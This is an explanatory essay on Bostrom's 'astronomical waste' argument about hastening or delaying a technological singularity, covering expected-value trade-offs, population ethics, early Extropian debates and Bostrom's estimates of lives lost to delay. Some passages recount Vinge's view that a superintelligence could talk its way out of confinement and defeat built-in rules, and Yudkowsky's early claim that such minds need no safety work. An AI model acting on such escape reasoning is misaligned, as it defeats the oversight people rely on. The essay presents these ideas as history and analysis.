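# Astronomical waste, and whether to hasten or delay a technological singularity

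## The question and the ideas it rests on

Astronomical waste is the loss of possible good lives while the resources of space go unused. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford University, introduced the term in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), a short paper on the pace of technological progress. He reasoned that a civilization with very advanced technology could settle other stars and support enormous numbers of people there, so every year of waiting for that technology means the loss of possible good lives. But hurrying can be dangerous, because the inventions that would make settling space possible, above all machines more intelligent than people, might destroy humanity before anyone leaves.

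Suppose a research project would bring such technology a year sooner but add a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction. Is the year worth the risk? People who agree on all the facts can still give opposite answers if they disagree about whose lives count.

### Machines, risks and odds

A *technological singularity* is a sharp acceleration in technological progress that follows the creation of intelligence greater than human. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) expected developments that people had placed a million years off to arrive within a century, and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He took the mechanism from the statistician I. J. Good. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that outdid people at all such work would design better machines, which would design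 still better ones. Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

The result of that process is called *superintelligence*. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. A program that can only play chess would not qualify, even if it beat every grandmaster. It would also have to outdo the best physicists, the best diplomats, and the best people in practically every other field.

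*Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) defines an *existential risk* as one where a bad outcome would end Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically cut its potential. A plague that killed everyone would qualify, but a world war fought with conventional weapons would not, because humanity could recover. A permanent halt to technological development would also qualify, even if people lived on comfortably for a long time, because they would never become what they could have been. So, by Bostrom's definition, waiting forever to build a safer machine would be an existential catastrophe, while waiting ten years would only be a delay.

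Waiting also exposes people to danger. The *background hazard* is the yearly chance of death or catastrophe while people wait for a new technology, and the *transition risk* is the one-off chance of catastrophe when superintelligence arrives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares these to the risks facing a heart patient, who has a small chance of a fatal attack each day without surgery but faces a large risk all at once from the operation. According to *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an essay on the same trade-off, "transition risk" is the philosopher Toby Ord's term for what Bostrom had earlier called "step risk".

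Nobody knows beforehand whether the project will end well, so the argument uses *expected value*, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Taking it is worth 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home is worth 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains, for an expected value of 0.4 × 10 = 4. The walker should take the umbrella because that has the higher expected value.

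The project yields to the same treatment. Let V be the value of humanity's whole future if the technology arrives on the early date, and let c be the part of V that a year's delay takes away. Let p be the chance of coming through safely on the slow path, and r the risk that hurrying adds on balance, once the dangers of the extra year of waiting are subtracted. Extinction counts as zero. Going slowly then has an expected value of p(V − c), and hurrying has an expected value of (p − r)V. Hurrying wins only if

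c/V > r/p.

If p is 0.9 and r is 0.001, the year must be worth more than 1/900 of everything the future would contain. Much of the literature is a dispute over how large c is relative to V, whether r is above zero, and what V should include.

Rearranging the inequality gives an *exchange rate*, the length of delay whose harm equals the benefit of a given reduction in existential risk. Bostrom estimated that reducing the risk by one percentage point would offset the harm of a delay of more than 10 million years.

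### Whose lives count, and when

*Total utilitarianism* holds that the best outcome has the greatest sum of wellbeing, including that of people who would exist only if we act in a certain way. *Population Ethics*, an introductory article, compares a world of 100 people at a wellbeing level of 10 with a world of 200 people at a level of 5. Each contains 1,000 units of wellbeing, so on this view they are equally good. Adding a new happy person increases the sum, just as improving an existing person's life does.

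A *person-affecting view* holds that acts matter only for how they affect people who exist or will exist anyway, so creating more people is not a gain in itself. The philosopher Jan Narveson gave the idea its slogan when, looking back on his 1967 paper, he explained that a utilitarian has a duty of "making people happy" but not of "making happy people". On this view, a couple who decide against having a child deprive nobody, however happy the child would have been.

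Any policy large enough to matter changes who meets whom and when they conceive, so different sperm fertilize different eggs. After a while each policy has its own population, and few of the people in it "will exist anyway." Bostrom concluded that the view therefore gives almost no weight to people not yet conceived. Its opposite is the *impersonal view*, which counts all possible future people, whoever they turn out to be. Total utilitarianism is the impersonal view that figures most in this debate.

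The one-year project shows how much the person-affecting view and total utilitarianism differ. Bostrom's figure is about 170,000 deaths a day, or some 62 million a year. If the new technology would have prevented most of them, a year's delay means tens of millions of deaths among the people a person-affecting view is concerned with. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, so the project looks like a good bet on that view. A total utilitarian counts the same deaths, but also counts every life that might be lived over billions of years, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing all of those is a much larger expected loss.

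*Time-discounting* gives a benefit less weight the later it comes. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out in 1983 that, at a rate of 5 percent a year, effects on people's welfare next year count for more than a thousand times as much as effects 200 years from now. He thought this indefensible because timing has no moral weight of its own. There are sound reasons to discount for uncertainty, such as the chance of not being alive to enjoy a benefit, but these belong in the probabilities. Any further discounting is pure time preference, which means caring less about something only because it comes later. A steep enough rate removes nearly all of the distant part of V, so other galaxies stop mattering. Bostrom's 2003 argument assumes no such rate, though he thought it could still hold with a mild one.

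### Why space comes into it

Other galaxies matter to this decision about research because the argument assumes that the value of the future grows with the number of good lives in it. That number depends on matter and energy, nearly all of which lie off Earth. Bostrom estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has roughly ten trillion stars, while Earth receives less than a billionth of the light from one of them, the Sun.

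This wealth is also running down, because stars burn whether or not anyone uses their light. The discussion site LessWrong describes the energy irrecoverably lost in a single year as enough to power a civilization like ours for many billions of years. People cannot reach other stars with present technology, so when the loss stops depends on how fast technology advances. Bostrom therefore estimates the loss from delay, and his most cautious count is that one second's delay loses over ten trillion possible lives.

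The argument assumes that the future lives would be worth living, that space settlement is feasible, and that no other civilization will have reached the stars first. Bostrom considered the first assumption modest because most people think lives today are worth living. He considered only the local supercluster partly because another civilization is more likely to have reached some part of a larger region first.

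"A year sooner" is also ambiguous. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Toby Ord represents the value of the future as the area under a curve that plots how well things go at each moment. What Ord calls an *advancement* shifts the whole curve to the left, so that everything in humanity's future happens earlier by the same amount. If humanity's end is set by a fixed date, such as when the stars go out, shifting the curve by a year adds a year of flourishing before the end. If the end also comes a year earlier, there is no extra year, and Ord finds that the change has negative value.

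### Two meanings of "astronomical waste"

Bostrom's paper is subtitled "The Opportunity Cost of Delayed Technological Development", and by waste he means what is lost through delay, while suns shine with nobody there to use their light. Later writers often use the phrase to mean something else. *Astronomical waste*, an entry on the EA Forum (the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good with limited money and time), distinguishes between the loss when expansion into space is delayed and the loss when it fails or goes badly. It also gives examples of the looser use. In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman wrote of the expected astronomical waste if an asteroid suddenly wiped out humanity, and in 2019 Siebe Rozendal wrote that extinction itself would be an "astronomical waste". The entry suggests calling this second idea "astronomical stakes", after the title of a talk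 Bostrom gave in 2015.

Deflecting the asteroid saves the future and delays nothing, so everyone who values the future wants it done, and nobody has to give anything up. The research project is different, because the value lost through delay is a reason to go ahead and the risk of extinction is a reason to hold back. Bostrom's paper is about cases of this kind. He first builds what looks like a case for the greatest possible haste, then brings in the chance of never settling space at all and reverses the advice. Using "waste" to mean extinction hides this conflict. It makes the first half of the paper redundant, and a reader may never learn that there was a case for speed to answer.

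The shift had begun by 2007, when the blogger Peter, in *Astronomical Waste*, a post on his Bayesian Investor Blog, summarized Bostrom's paper as an argument that philanthropy should go mainly to preventing disasters that would cause the extinction of intelligent life. This is a fair summary of the paper's main conclusion, but it omits that Bostrom would accept millions of years of delay to reduce that risk. It also omits his separate discussion of person-affecting views, on which speed regains much of its importance. In what follows, astronomical waste means only the value lost through delay.

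### Who has argued about it

*Macrostrategy* is the study of how present actions affect the long-term outcome for humanity. A typical question is whether the world should want superintelligence sooner or later, while whether to fund one laboratory is too narrow. According to the EA Forum's entry *Macrostrategy*, Bostrom pioneered the field. It is still tiny, and in *Macrostrategy research* the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours guesses that only dozens of people do dedicated work of this kind on AI, and notes that they haven't agreed on what to call it.

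People were already arguing over pace on the Extropian mailing list in the 1990s, before the argument had its name. The list's members were enthusiasts for life extension, space settlement and machine intelligence. An Extropian writer, Mark Plus, coined "Singularitarian" in 1991 for anyone who believed in the singularity, and the word later came to mean someone who works to bring it about. Eliezer Yudkowsky helped to found the Singularity Institute in 2000 to do that work. Its members and Bostrom knew one another's ideas, and in his 2002 paper on existential risk Bostrom thanked Brian Atkins, another of the institute's founders, for comments.

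Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and its Macrostrategy Research Group studied existential risk, population ethics and the prospects for superintelligence. By the time the institute closed, much of the discussion had moved to LessWrong, which Yudkowsky started in 2009, and to the Effective Altruism Forum, and it continues on both sites. When LessWrong readers questioned the person-affecting stance of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* in 2026, Bostrom replied that he would not argue it was the correct one, or the one he would endorse all things considered.

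Four positions have come out of these exchanges, and Bostrom has set out a version of three of them.

- Hurry: humanity should reach the singularity as soon as it can, because people suffer and die while it waits and because a superintelligence could protect it from other dangers.
- Put safety before speed: since the future could last for billions of years, even a small gain in the chance of reaching it is worth a very long delay, as Bostrom argued in 2003.
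- Hurry for the sake of people now alive: they will die of age and disease if superintelligence comes too late, so they have reason to accept a substantial risk of catastrophe to get it in time, which is where Bostrom's models of 2026 often lead.
- Change the direction of progress instead of its pace: by *differential technological development*, Bostrom's term for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding protective ones, a society would try to have vaccines before it has engineered plagues, and Ord (2024), in *On the value of advancing progress*, recommends a shift of this kind unless researchers can learn whether faster progress also hastens humanity's end.

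## The early case for reaching the singularity quickly

The advice to hurry goes back at least to I. J. Good, who called superintelligent machines "ultraintelligent". *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Gizmodo noted that writers who quote his account of how such machines would improve themselves almost always leave that sentence out. As a result, Good is better known for that account than for his advice to hurry.

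Good (1962) expected science to develop explosively once a machine could design its own successor, with medicine making "giant strides every month". He also expected unemployment, and overpopulation because disease would disappear. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) had already warned that the explosion could lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) proposed an association to deal with the dangers. By 1998 he suspected that "survival" in the opening sentence of his 1965 paper should be "extinction".

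In his 1993 essay, Vernor Vinge argued that nobody can prevent the singularity. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids the next step only ensures that someone else takes it first. Vinge did not urge anyone to hurry, and he admitted that he would sometimes rather have viewed the event from a thousand years away than from twenty.

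He also didn't think people could keep a superintelligence confined. A mind running a million times faster than its keepers would live through a year in about half a minute of their time, and over several such years it could think of "helpful advice" that happened to set it free. He expected built-in rules to fail too, because rules strict enough to work would make the machine less capable, and competitors would build the unrestricted version.

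Vinge still thought people could influence how the singularity began, just as a small push can determine where an avalanche starts. He suggested more work on computer networks and interfaces that amplify human intelligence, because these might lead to a singularity that people take part in, but he was unsure this would be safe. People with amplified intelligence could become a sinister elite with all the aggression that evolution gave them, and a mind built from scratch might turn out kinder. Even if the singularity is inevitable, that alone is no reason to want it sooner.

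### Haste as the meaning of life

In November 1996, at seventeen, Eliezer Yudkowsky (1996) announced a web page called *Staring into the Singularity* on the Extropian mailing list. The page offered an "Interim Meaning Of Life": "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

Yudkowsky (1996) explained the reasoning two weeks later in a post headed *Re: Singularity-worship*. People cross a room to get a tissue, they want the tissue to stop an itch, and they want the itch to stop because evolution made itching unpleasant. He argued that anyone who keeps asking why will end at a goal that evolution or upbringing put there without justifying it. He thought there could also be a goal that justified itself and held for every mind, though he did not know what it was. A far more intelligent mind would routinely question all its goals, so it would look for this one and might find it. Until then, he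 thought, the best thing a person could do was help create such minds.

If this is right, there is no safety problem to solve before the singularity. Extropians called these minds "Powers", a word from Vinge's fiction, and Yudkowsky concluded that "the Powers will be ethical and they won't knock us off." He argued that the Powers would know of any objective meaning in human lives, and that if there was none, "ethically speaking" he did not care whether the Powers ground people up for spare atoms. He opposed giving machines fixed rules like Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics. He thought such rules could backfire badly, because a Power would act ethically only if the purpose it discovered could override its built-in goals. In another post that November, Yudkowsky predicted that Powers would never fight each other, because they would all share one obvious system of ethics.

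Other members of the list doubted this. One, signing as Twirlip of Greymist (1996), asked how Yudkowsky could be sure that his model still held so far beyond human minds, and why the meaning of life should be the same for every observer: "My meaning of a chicken's life is to feed me." Another critic, whom Yudkowsky (1996) quoted in his reply, wrote that there would be no singularity, just as there was no heaven, and that a good future would take critical thinking and hard work. Hara Ra (1996) remarked that replacing "Powers" with "God" turned the thread into theology.

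In the passage Hara Ra was answering, Yudkowsky conceded that he could not disprove the existence of Powers not bound by ethics. He wrote that whether a Power followed the ethics it discovered would depend on how far it could redesign itself. So a machine might find the right goal and still pursue the one it started with.

Nick Bostrom pressed this point in December 1998. Yudkowsky had argued that if something really was the moral thing to do, superintelligent beings would follow the same reasoning and do it, and that if morality did not bind them "we have a REAL problem". In a reply that Yudkowsky (1998) quoted, Bostrom said he was "not at all certain" that a superintelligence would be moral. Some very intelligent people are very wicked, and he saw no reason why that should stop being possible above some level of intelligence. The next day Bostrom (1998) separated understanding morality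 from following it, since a skilled fraudster can understand honesty very well without being honest. A superintelligence could work out what people mean by "good" and "right", even where they had never defined the words, but its builders would still have to give it those values.

### Nanotechnology as a deadline

By 1999 Yudkowsky was putting a practical argument ahead of the altruistic one. In a message quoted by den Otter (1999), another member of the list, he called the altruistic argument "a supplement" to the practical one, which was that without some kind of transhuman intelligence "*real soon*, we're dead meat." He had in mind the danger of nanotechnology, the construction of things molecule by molecule, and above all its use in war.

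He had not always seen this as a race. In November 1996 Yudkowsky (1996) wrote to a nanotechnology enthusiast that the singularity would arrive in about 2025, long before nanotechnology became familiar. He assumed that computers doubled in power every 18 months and would need to go from 10¹² to 10¹⁷ operations a second to match a brain, which would take about 17 doublings, or 25 years. After that the machines would do the research themselves. Each doubling would still take 18 months of their own time, but they would think twice as fast after each one, so the doublings would take 18 months, then 9, then 4.5, and so on. These times add up to three years, after which computing power would be infinite. In the same letter he called these arguments "totally implausible", too optimistic in one way and too pessimistic in another.

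Three years later the order had changed. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) estimated when each technology would arrive at the current rate of progress if no singularity came first: nanotechnology in about 2010, AI in 2020, and uploading, the copying of a human mind into a computer, in 2040. At that rate, AI would come ten years too late. He thought money and programmers could close this gap but not the one for uploading, so he set a target of 2010 for a self-improving AI and said 2005 would be better. He meant these as deadlines for beating more destructive technologies, and did not think they were the most likely dates.

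He expected nanotechnology to lead to war because it lacks the limitations that had made nuclear war unlikely. Powerful organizations would race to develop the weapons and then use them for blackmail or attack, and most people on Earth would probably be casualties. He admitted he found it hard to picture the steps that would lead to this.

The *Plan* also explains how he weighed such risks, using illustrative odds. One action has a 30 percent chance of leading to a nanotechnological war and a 50 percent chance of leading to a singularity. A more cautious action lowers these chances to 20 and 45 percent. If a singularity is worth 1, a war 0, and neither outcome x, the first action is worth 0.5 + 0.2x and the second 0.45 + 0.35x, so the cautious action is better only if x is more than one third.

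Yudkowsky did not believe that the world could stay in the third state, because life as people knew it would end "either when we blow ourselves up or invent better minds". The value of x is therefore the chance that things go well later, and in the March 1999 message he gave humanity no more than a 30 percent chance of making it. With x at 0.3, the bolder action scores slightly higher, at 0.56 against 0.555. He said he never used the arithmetic and relied on rough comparisons instead.

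In terms of the inequality c/V > r/p, Yudkowsky thought that r, the net risk added by hurrying, was negative. Hurrying would make people safer, so he saw no trade-off between speed and survival. He also put survival first. The first rule of the *Plan* is "Don't toast the planet; don't lose permanently", and in case nanotechnology came before AI, he wanted space stations where part of humanity could live through the war, because survivors would build an AI "sooner or later". Bostrom defended a similar priority in 2003, but the two disagreed about which pace was safe.

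Den Otter raised several objections to the plan. He thought a space vehicle could carry some people to safety, so a war need not kill everyone. In July 1999 he pointed out that Yudkowsky's own forecasts at the time, nanotechnology in 2015 and AI in 2020, left five years in which civilization could be destroyed. This objection works against anyone who merely waits for AI, but Yudkowsky proposed to speed AI up until the gap closed. If he could not close it, hurrying would not protect anyone from the war.

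Yudkowsky and Den Otter disagreed more deeply over what kind of singularity to accept. Yudkowsky thought people could not "afford to be choosy", since AI Powers might be no more hostile than Powers who had once been human. Den Otter answered that people must be choosy, and that a rational person would do almost anything to delay the singularity until he could become superintelligent himself. Another member, Michael Lorrey, objected that this was impractical because the first uploads would be expensive. Den Otter's delay would also benefit whoever was uploaded first but offer little to everyone else.

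No nanotechnological war had happened by 2015, or has happened since, so the deadline was wrong. But the same reasoning applies to any danger that grows while people wait and that a superintelligence could remove. Bostrom also argued for developing superintelligence before advanced nanotechnology.

### Deaths, bans and relinquishment

Yudkowsky (2000) gave the humanitarian reason for haste in *The Singularitarian Principles*. About 150,000 people die every day, and he hoped a superintelligence would end death, poverty, cruelty and other evils. His four grandparents were alive, and he wanted them to live to see it.

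He saw no benefit in waiting that would offset these deaths. He thought someone would eventually create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that leaving the matter to a later generation "would not alter the fundamental options facing the human species". This assumes that the later generation would be no better at building a safe machine. Twenty more years of research might improve the chance of a good outcome, even if the options stayed the same.

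In April 2000 Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, gave the opposite advice in a *Wired* article called *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. Joy feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves, and because a small group might use them to do enormous damage without the rare materials and large facilities that nuclear weapons require. He called for relinquishment, meaning that people should give up developing the technologies that are too dangerous and limit their pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

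Yudkowsky had set out his case against such a policy three months earlier. It is striking because he feared nanotechnology as much as Joy did, and banning it would have removed his deadline. He still opposed a ban, for these reasons:

- If Western democracies slowed or banned nanotechnology, rogue states or terrorists would develop it. He favored stopping the spread of nuclear weapons but thought that refusing to develop them in the 1940s could have handed victory to Hitler or Stalin.
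- For everyone who loves AI and fears nanotechnology, someone else probably feels the reverse. If each side tries to suppress the other's work, both lose to people with less foresight.
- Fear of technology spreads, so a law against nanotechnology would prepare the ground for laws against AI.
- He might be wrong about which technology is dangerous, and AI might need hardware that only nanotechnology can provide.

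Members of the list who did not share his optimism also rejected relinquishment. *Otter vs. Yudkowsky* (Yudkowsky, 2000) quotes a March 2000 passage in which den Otter wrote that stopping progress was neither possible nor desirable, since "nature's default death sentence is still upon us". Yet he expected advanced technologies to kill everyone sooner or later. Escape into space seemed to him the only way out, though he conceded that it would not help much against AI.

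These replies are strongest against a ban that only some countries obey, and much weaker as reasons for haste. A laboratory that spends an extra year testing its machine does not suppress anyone's research or push it into secrecy. It risks letting a rival finish first, but that is a reason for speed only if the rival is less careful.

### From haste to safe goals

In the *Plan*, which he published on January 1, 2000, Yudkowsky wrote that people were in no position to be "picky, at all, about what kind of Singularity we get". The Singularity Institute was founded that July, and within a year he was working on the question of what kind of Singularity people would get.

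The *Principles*, as he revised them in April 2001, show his views partway through a change. He recalled having once been sure that "superintelligent meant super-ethical", and in brackets he still called this "probably true". But he now marked as "unknown" whether such ethics would look to humans like kindness and love, and he wrote that the invention of "Friendly AI" had made things more complicated. He still held in the same text that humanity's best chance of survival was to create the singularity "as fast as possible".

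Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, treated benevolence as an engineering problem and set out to describe the design that would make an AI benevolent. He expected AI minds to differ from human ones, partly in ways their designers could choose. He was giving up the premise that a sufficiently intelligent mind would find and adopt the right goals, whatever goals its makers had given it. Bostrom had questioned the same premise in 1998.

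Yudkowsky began to doubt the premise while he still wanted to move quickly, and for a time he wanted both speed and a friendly design. The institute later stated its purpose as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* describes Yudkowsky as a former evangelist for superintelligence who changed his mind "very radically", and in 2025 he published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares.

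Without that premise, the Interim Meaning of Life fails, because a machine that keeps its original goals will not search for meaning. The advice not to be picky fails too. The *Principles* also describe a more extreme scenario, the "Shiva-Singularity", in which superintelligence is certain to exterminate humanity. People might still choose to create it, because dying "in the creation of something better" seemed less pointless than dying of old age. This makes sense only if greater intelligence is better in itself, and a superintelligence with trivial or cruel goals is hard to call better.

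Vinge's argument that competition will defeat a ban does not depend on any view about the ethics of machines, and neither do most of Yudkowsky's objections to suppression. The arguments from daily deaths and from nanotechnology hold only if the superintelligence cares about people. An indifferent one will not cure them or protect them from a war, and Yudkowsky had preferred a superintelligence to a superweapon because "intelligence can have conscience". Both arguments are still reasons to want a superintelligence with good goals soon, and to start work on those goals early.

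## Bostrom's count of the lives lost to delay

The deaths that Yudkowsky gave as a reason for haste come to fewer than two a second. Bostrom's most cautious figure for the cost of delay is over ten trillion lives a second. His figure is so much larger because it includes all the people who could have lived around the stars of the Virgo Supercluster but will never be born if space settlement starts late.

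*Astronomical Waste* contains three estimates of this loss. Bostrom took the first from Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, and worked out the other two. Their papers opened an online symposium of the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* in June 2002, as its editor, Mark Walker (2002), announced in *Practical Cosmology Symposium*. Bostrom's paper appeared in the journal *Utilitas* the next year.

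### Ćirković's estimate from entropy

Ćirković (2002), in *Cosmological Forecast and Its Practical Significance*, imagined a civilization whose astronomers believe that the universe can support life forever. It has no reason to hurry into space, and in the longer version of the paper, *Forecast for the Next Eon*, everybody there is "happy and relaxed". Then the astronomers discover that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, so distant regions will pass out of reach and life cannot continue forever. If the civilization wants as many moments of conscious experience as possible, it should start settling other stars early. Ćirković thought that humanity was making a similar discovery.

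He then estimated what a late start would cost. Entropy measures how far energy has degraded into forms that can do no more work, and stars produce it constantly by pouring light into empty space. The stars of the local supercluster together shine at least 10¹² times as brightly as the Sun. Ćirković asked how many bits of information a civilization could process with a century of that light. The energy needed per bit falls with temperature, so he assumed computers running at 2.73 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of the faint radiation that fills space. If they turned a tenth of the energy into useful work, they could process 5 × 10⁶⁹ bits. He divided this by 10²³ bits, the physicist Freeman Dyson's estimate of the complexity of a human being:

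5 × 10⁶⁹ ÷ 10²³ = 5 × 10⁴⁶ lifetimes per century.

Ćirković placed such estimates "on the very fringe" of founded scientific speculation, but he considered his own a lower limit. It leaves out other sources of entropy, such as the formation of black holes, and the extra danger to a civilization that stays in one place.

Bostrom disagreed that the estimate was a lower limit. It assumes that people could put the lost entropy to productive use, which no known technology comes close to doing. A lower bound should hold even if future technology falls short of that. The divisor is also doubtful, because 10²³ bits is a measure of a person's complexity, and a lifetime of thought may take far more. Bostrom estimated that the brain performs up to 10¹⁷ operations a second. If each operation used one bit, a brain working at the highest rate would use 10²³ bits in less than twelve days.

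### Minds run on computers

For his own estimate, Bostrom relied on machines that engineers had already outlined on paper. He multiplied the number of stars in the supercluster by the computing power available from each, then divided by the computing power of a human mind:

10¹³ stars × 10⁴² operations per second ÷ 10¹⁷ operations per second = 10³⁸ minds.

The supercluster could run 10³⁸ minds at once. If a life lasts about a century, a century of delay loses 10³⁸ lives. A century has about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so the loss is about 3 × 10²⁸ lives a second, which Bostrom gives as about 10²⁹.

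Most of these losses would come long after the second of delay. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), a paper on the far future of civilizations, uses 50 megaparsecs, about 160 million light-years, as a typical size for a supercluster, so settlers would need tens of millions of years to reach most of the stars. But if they follow the same route whenever they leave, as Ćirković assumed, leaving a second late means reaching every star a second late. Each star shines unused for one more second, and the estimate is based on the total of those seconds.

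The computing power of a star is the least certain of the three inputs. Bostrom took his estimate from *Matrioshka Brains*, a manuscript by Robert Bradbury, who proposed surrounding a star with nested shells of computers. Each shell would run on the waste heat of the shell inside it. Bradbury described the paper as "more a collection of notes" than an organized presentation.

The computers in the shells would be of a kind the engineer Eric Drexler described in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*, with moving parts built molecule by molecule. According to Bostrom's *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* (2001), Drexler's design for a machine the size of a sugar cube, excluding cooling and power supply, would perform 10²¹ instructions a second. Reaching 10⁴² operations a second would take 10²¹ such cubes, which packed together would fill a block 100 kilometers on each side.

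Nobody could run such a block, because it would overheat. Bradbury (1999), in *Reversible computing & MBrains*, quoted Drexler's figure of about 10¹² watts per cubic meter, which "exceeds any possible means of cooling". The builders would have to spread the cubes among radiators and cooling fluid, which Bradbury expected to weigh far more than the computers. At that power density, 10²¹ cubes would also use more than twice the energy the Sun gives off. So 10⁴² is close to the most that a star like the Sun could power with Drexler's machines, and the number would be lower if his design fell short.

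Physics allows more than this. Centauri Dreams' *A Black Cloud of Computation* (2021) gives the maximum efficiency of ordinary computing at room temperature as 3.5 × 10¹³ bit operations per erg (10⁻⁷ joules). At that efficiency, the Sun could power about 10⁴⁷ bit operations a second. Eddison, Marsden and colleagues (2017) calculated in *Matrioshka Brain* that a structure like Bradbury's would be 9 × 10¹⁸ times as powerful as the fastest supercomputer of the time. It would perform about 10³⁶ operations a second, a millionth of Bradbury's estimate.

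The figure for the brain has a clearer origin. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second along each connection, and 5 bits per signal to get 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he rounded to 10¹⁷. He thought the true value could not be much higher but might be much lower, since many neurons seem to do the same work. In Edge's *The Singularity*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whom Bostrom also cites, estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second.

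In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) instead based his estimate on the retina. He compared it with computer programs that detect edges and motion, and concluded that it does the work of a computer running a billion instructions a second. The brain is 100,000 times larger, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions a second. Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁷ is a thousand times higher, so his count of lives is a thousand times smaller than Moravec's figure would give. Bostrom's figure could still be too low. Arbital's *Cosmic endowment*, a reference page that also uses 10⁴² operations per star, expresses doubt that 100 operations a second would be enough to simulate one connection between neurons faithfully.

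Simulated people would need surroundings too, but Bostrom thought these would add little to the computation required. The human senses take in about 10⁸ bits a second, which is negligible next to 10¹⁷ operations a second, and a programmer could leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior.

All of this assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious. Bostrom took this as given in his paper on simulation, though he admitted that it was "not entirely uncontroversial". If it is false, the computers would contain nobody, and delaying them would lose no lives.

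### Biological people only

To avoid that assumption, Bostrom made a third estimate, for people with ordinary bodies. He supposed that an average star could support 10¹⁰ of them, somewhat more than Earth's present population. The supercluster would then hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay would lose more than 10¹³ lives.

He cited no source for the figure of 10¹⁰ and did not say whether these people would live on planets or in artificial habitats. But the figure is modest for a civilization that can travel between galaxies, since the Earth already supports nearly that many people on a tiny fraction of the Sun's light.

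Each estimate comes from multiplying and dividing several inputs, so an error of a factor of a thousand in one input changes the result by the same factor. The table shows some of the possibilities, all assuming that a life lasts a century.

| Estimate | Lives per century | Lives per second |
|---|---|---|
| From entropy | 5 × 10⁴⁶ | 2 × 10³⁷ |
| Minds on computers | 10³⁸ | 3 × 10²⁸ |
| Same, with 10¹⁴ operations per second for a brain | 10⁴¹ | 3 × 10³¹ |
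| Same, with a thousandth of the computing power per star | 10³⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Same, with all three inputs a thousand times less favorable | 10²⁹ | 3 × 10¹⁹ |
| Biological people | 10²³ | 3 × 10¹³ |
| Same, with ten million people per star | 10²⁰ | 3 × 10¹⁰ |

Even the lowest figure is thirty billion lives a second, several times the number of people now alive. Bostrom wrote that the exact numbers did not matter, only "the fact that they are huge", and they remain huge despite errors of this size.

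A false assumption could undermine Bostrom's argument more than a bad estimate. Delay loses nothing if the stars are out of reach or already occupied, and it does good if future lives would be bad. Peter, the blogger who summarized the paper in 2007, considered the objection that population growth would leave people in the distant future with lives barely worth living. He thought the risk of this would have to be well above 50 percent to make much difference to Bostrom's conclusion. Bostrom himself answered that a civilization able to settle the supercluster could probably provide at least the minimum conditions for a good life.

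Probabilities can account for such doubts. Someone who puts the chance that all the assumptions are true at only one in a thousand should divide the expected loss by a thousand. If only biological people are counted, that still leaves thirty billion lives lost for each second of delay.

### The apparent case for maximum speed

If a second is worth that much, speeding up technology seems to do more good than almost anything else. By the biological estimate, a charity that saves a million lives achieves less than an inventor who brings settlement forward by a ten-millionth of a second. Bostrom extended this reasoning to the "enabling factors" of technology, such as economic productivity, so anyone who makes an economy slightly more efficient might also bring settlement closer.

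This reasoning works only if time gained now leads to an earlier start to settlement. Suppose engineers invent a better engine a year early but then have to wait for a power source that arrives on its original date. Settlement starts no sooner, so the early engine saves none of the lives in the count. Bostrom's figures give the value of an earlier start, but they don't show how much any particular invention would contribute to one.

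The case also depends on what someone values, though it does not require utilitarianism. Bostrom allowed for views on which a good life consists of meaningful relationships, noble character or the appreciation of beauty as well as happiness. He set two conditions:

- The view must be aggregative, which means that one person's welfare does not count for less because many other people are also happy. Someone who thinks that a trillion good lives are hardly better than a billion will see little loss in the empty supercluster.
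- The view must not involve time-discounting.

He thought both conditions could be relaxed. A person might value diversity, for example, and find that each additional billion people adds less of it. The loss would still be enormous if another significant part of what they value kept growing with the number of lives. Critics of aggregation reject even this weaker condition.

The condition on time can be relaxed less than Bostrom's remark about "some degree" of discounting suggests. At 1 percent a year, a life a thousand years from now counts for about one twenty-thousandth of a life today. Ten trillion such lives would count as roughly 500 million, still a great many, but at 5 percent they would count for much less than one. A thousand years is also a short time for settling a supercluster. Over ten million years, a rate of one thousandth of a percent a year divides the value of a life by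 more than 10⁴³, which cancels even the estimate for minds on computers. Unless the rate is close to zero or falls over time, only the nearer stars can matter.

### What the count leaves out

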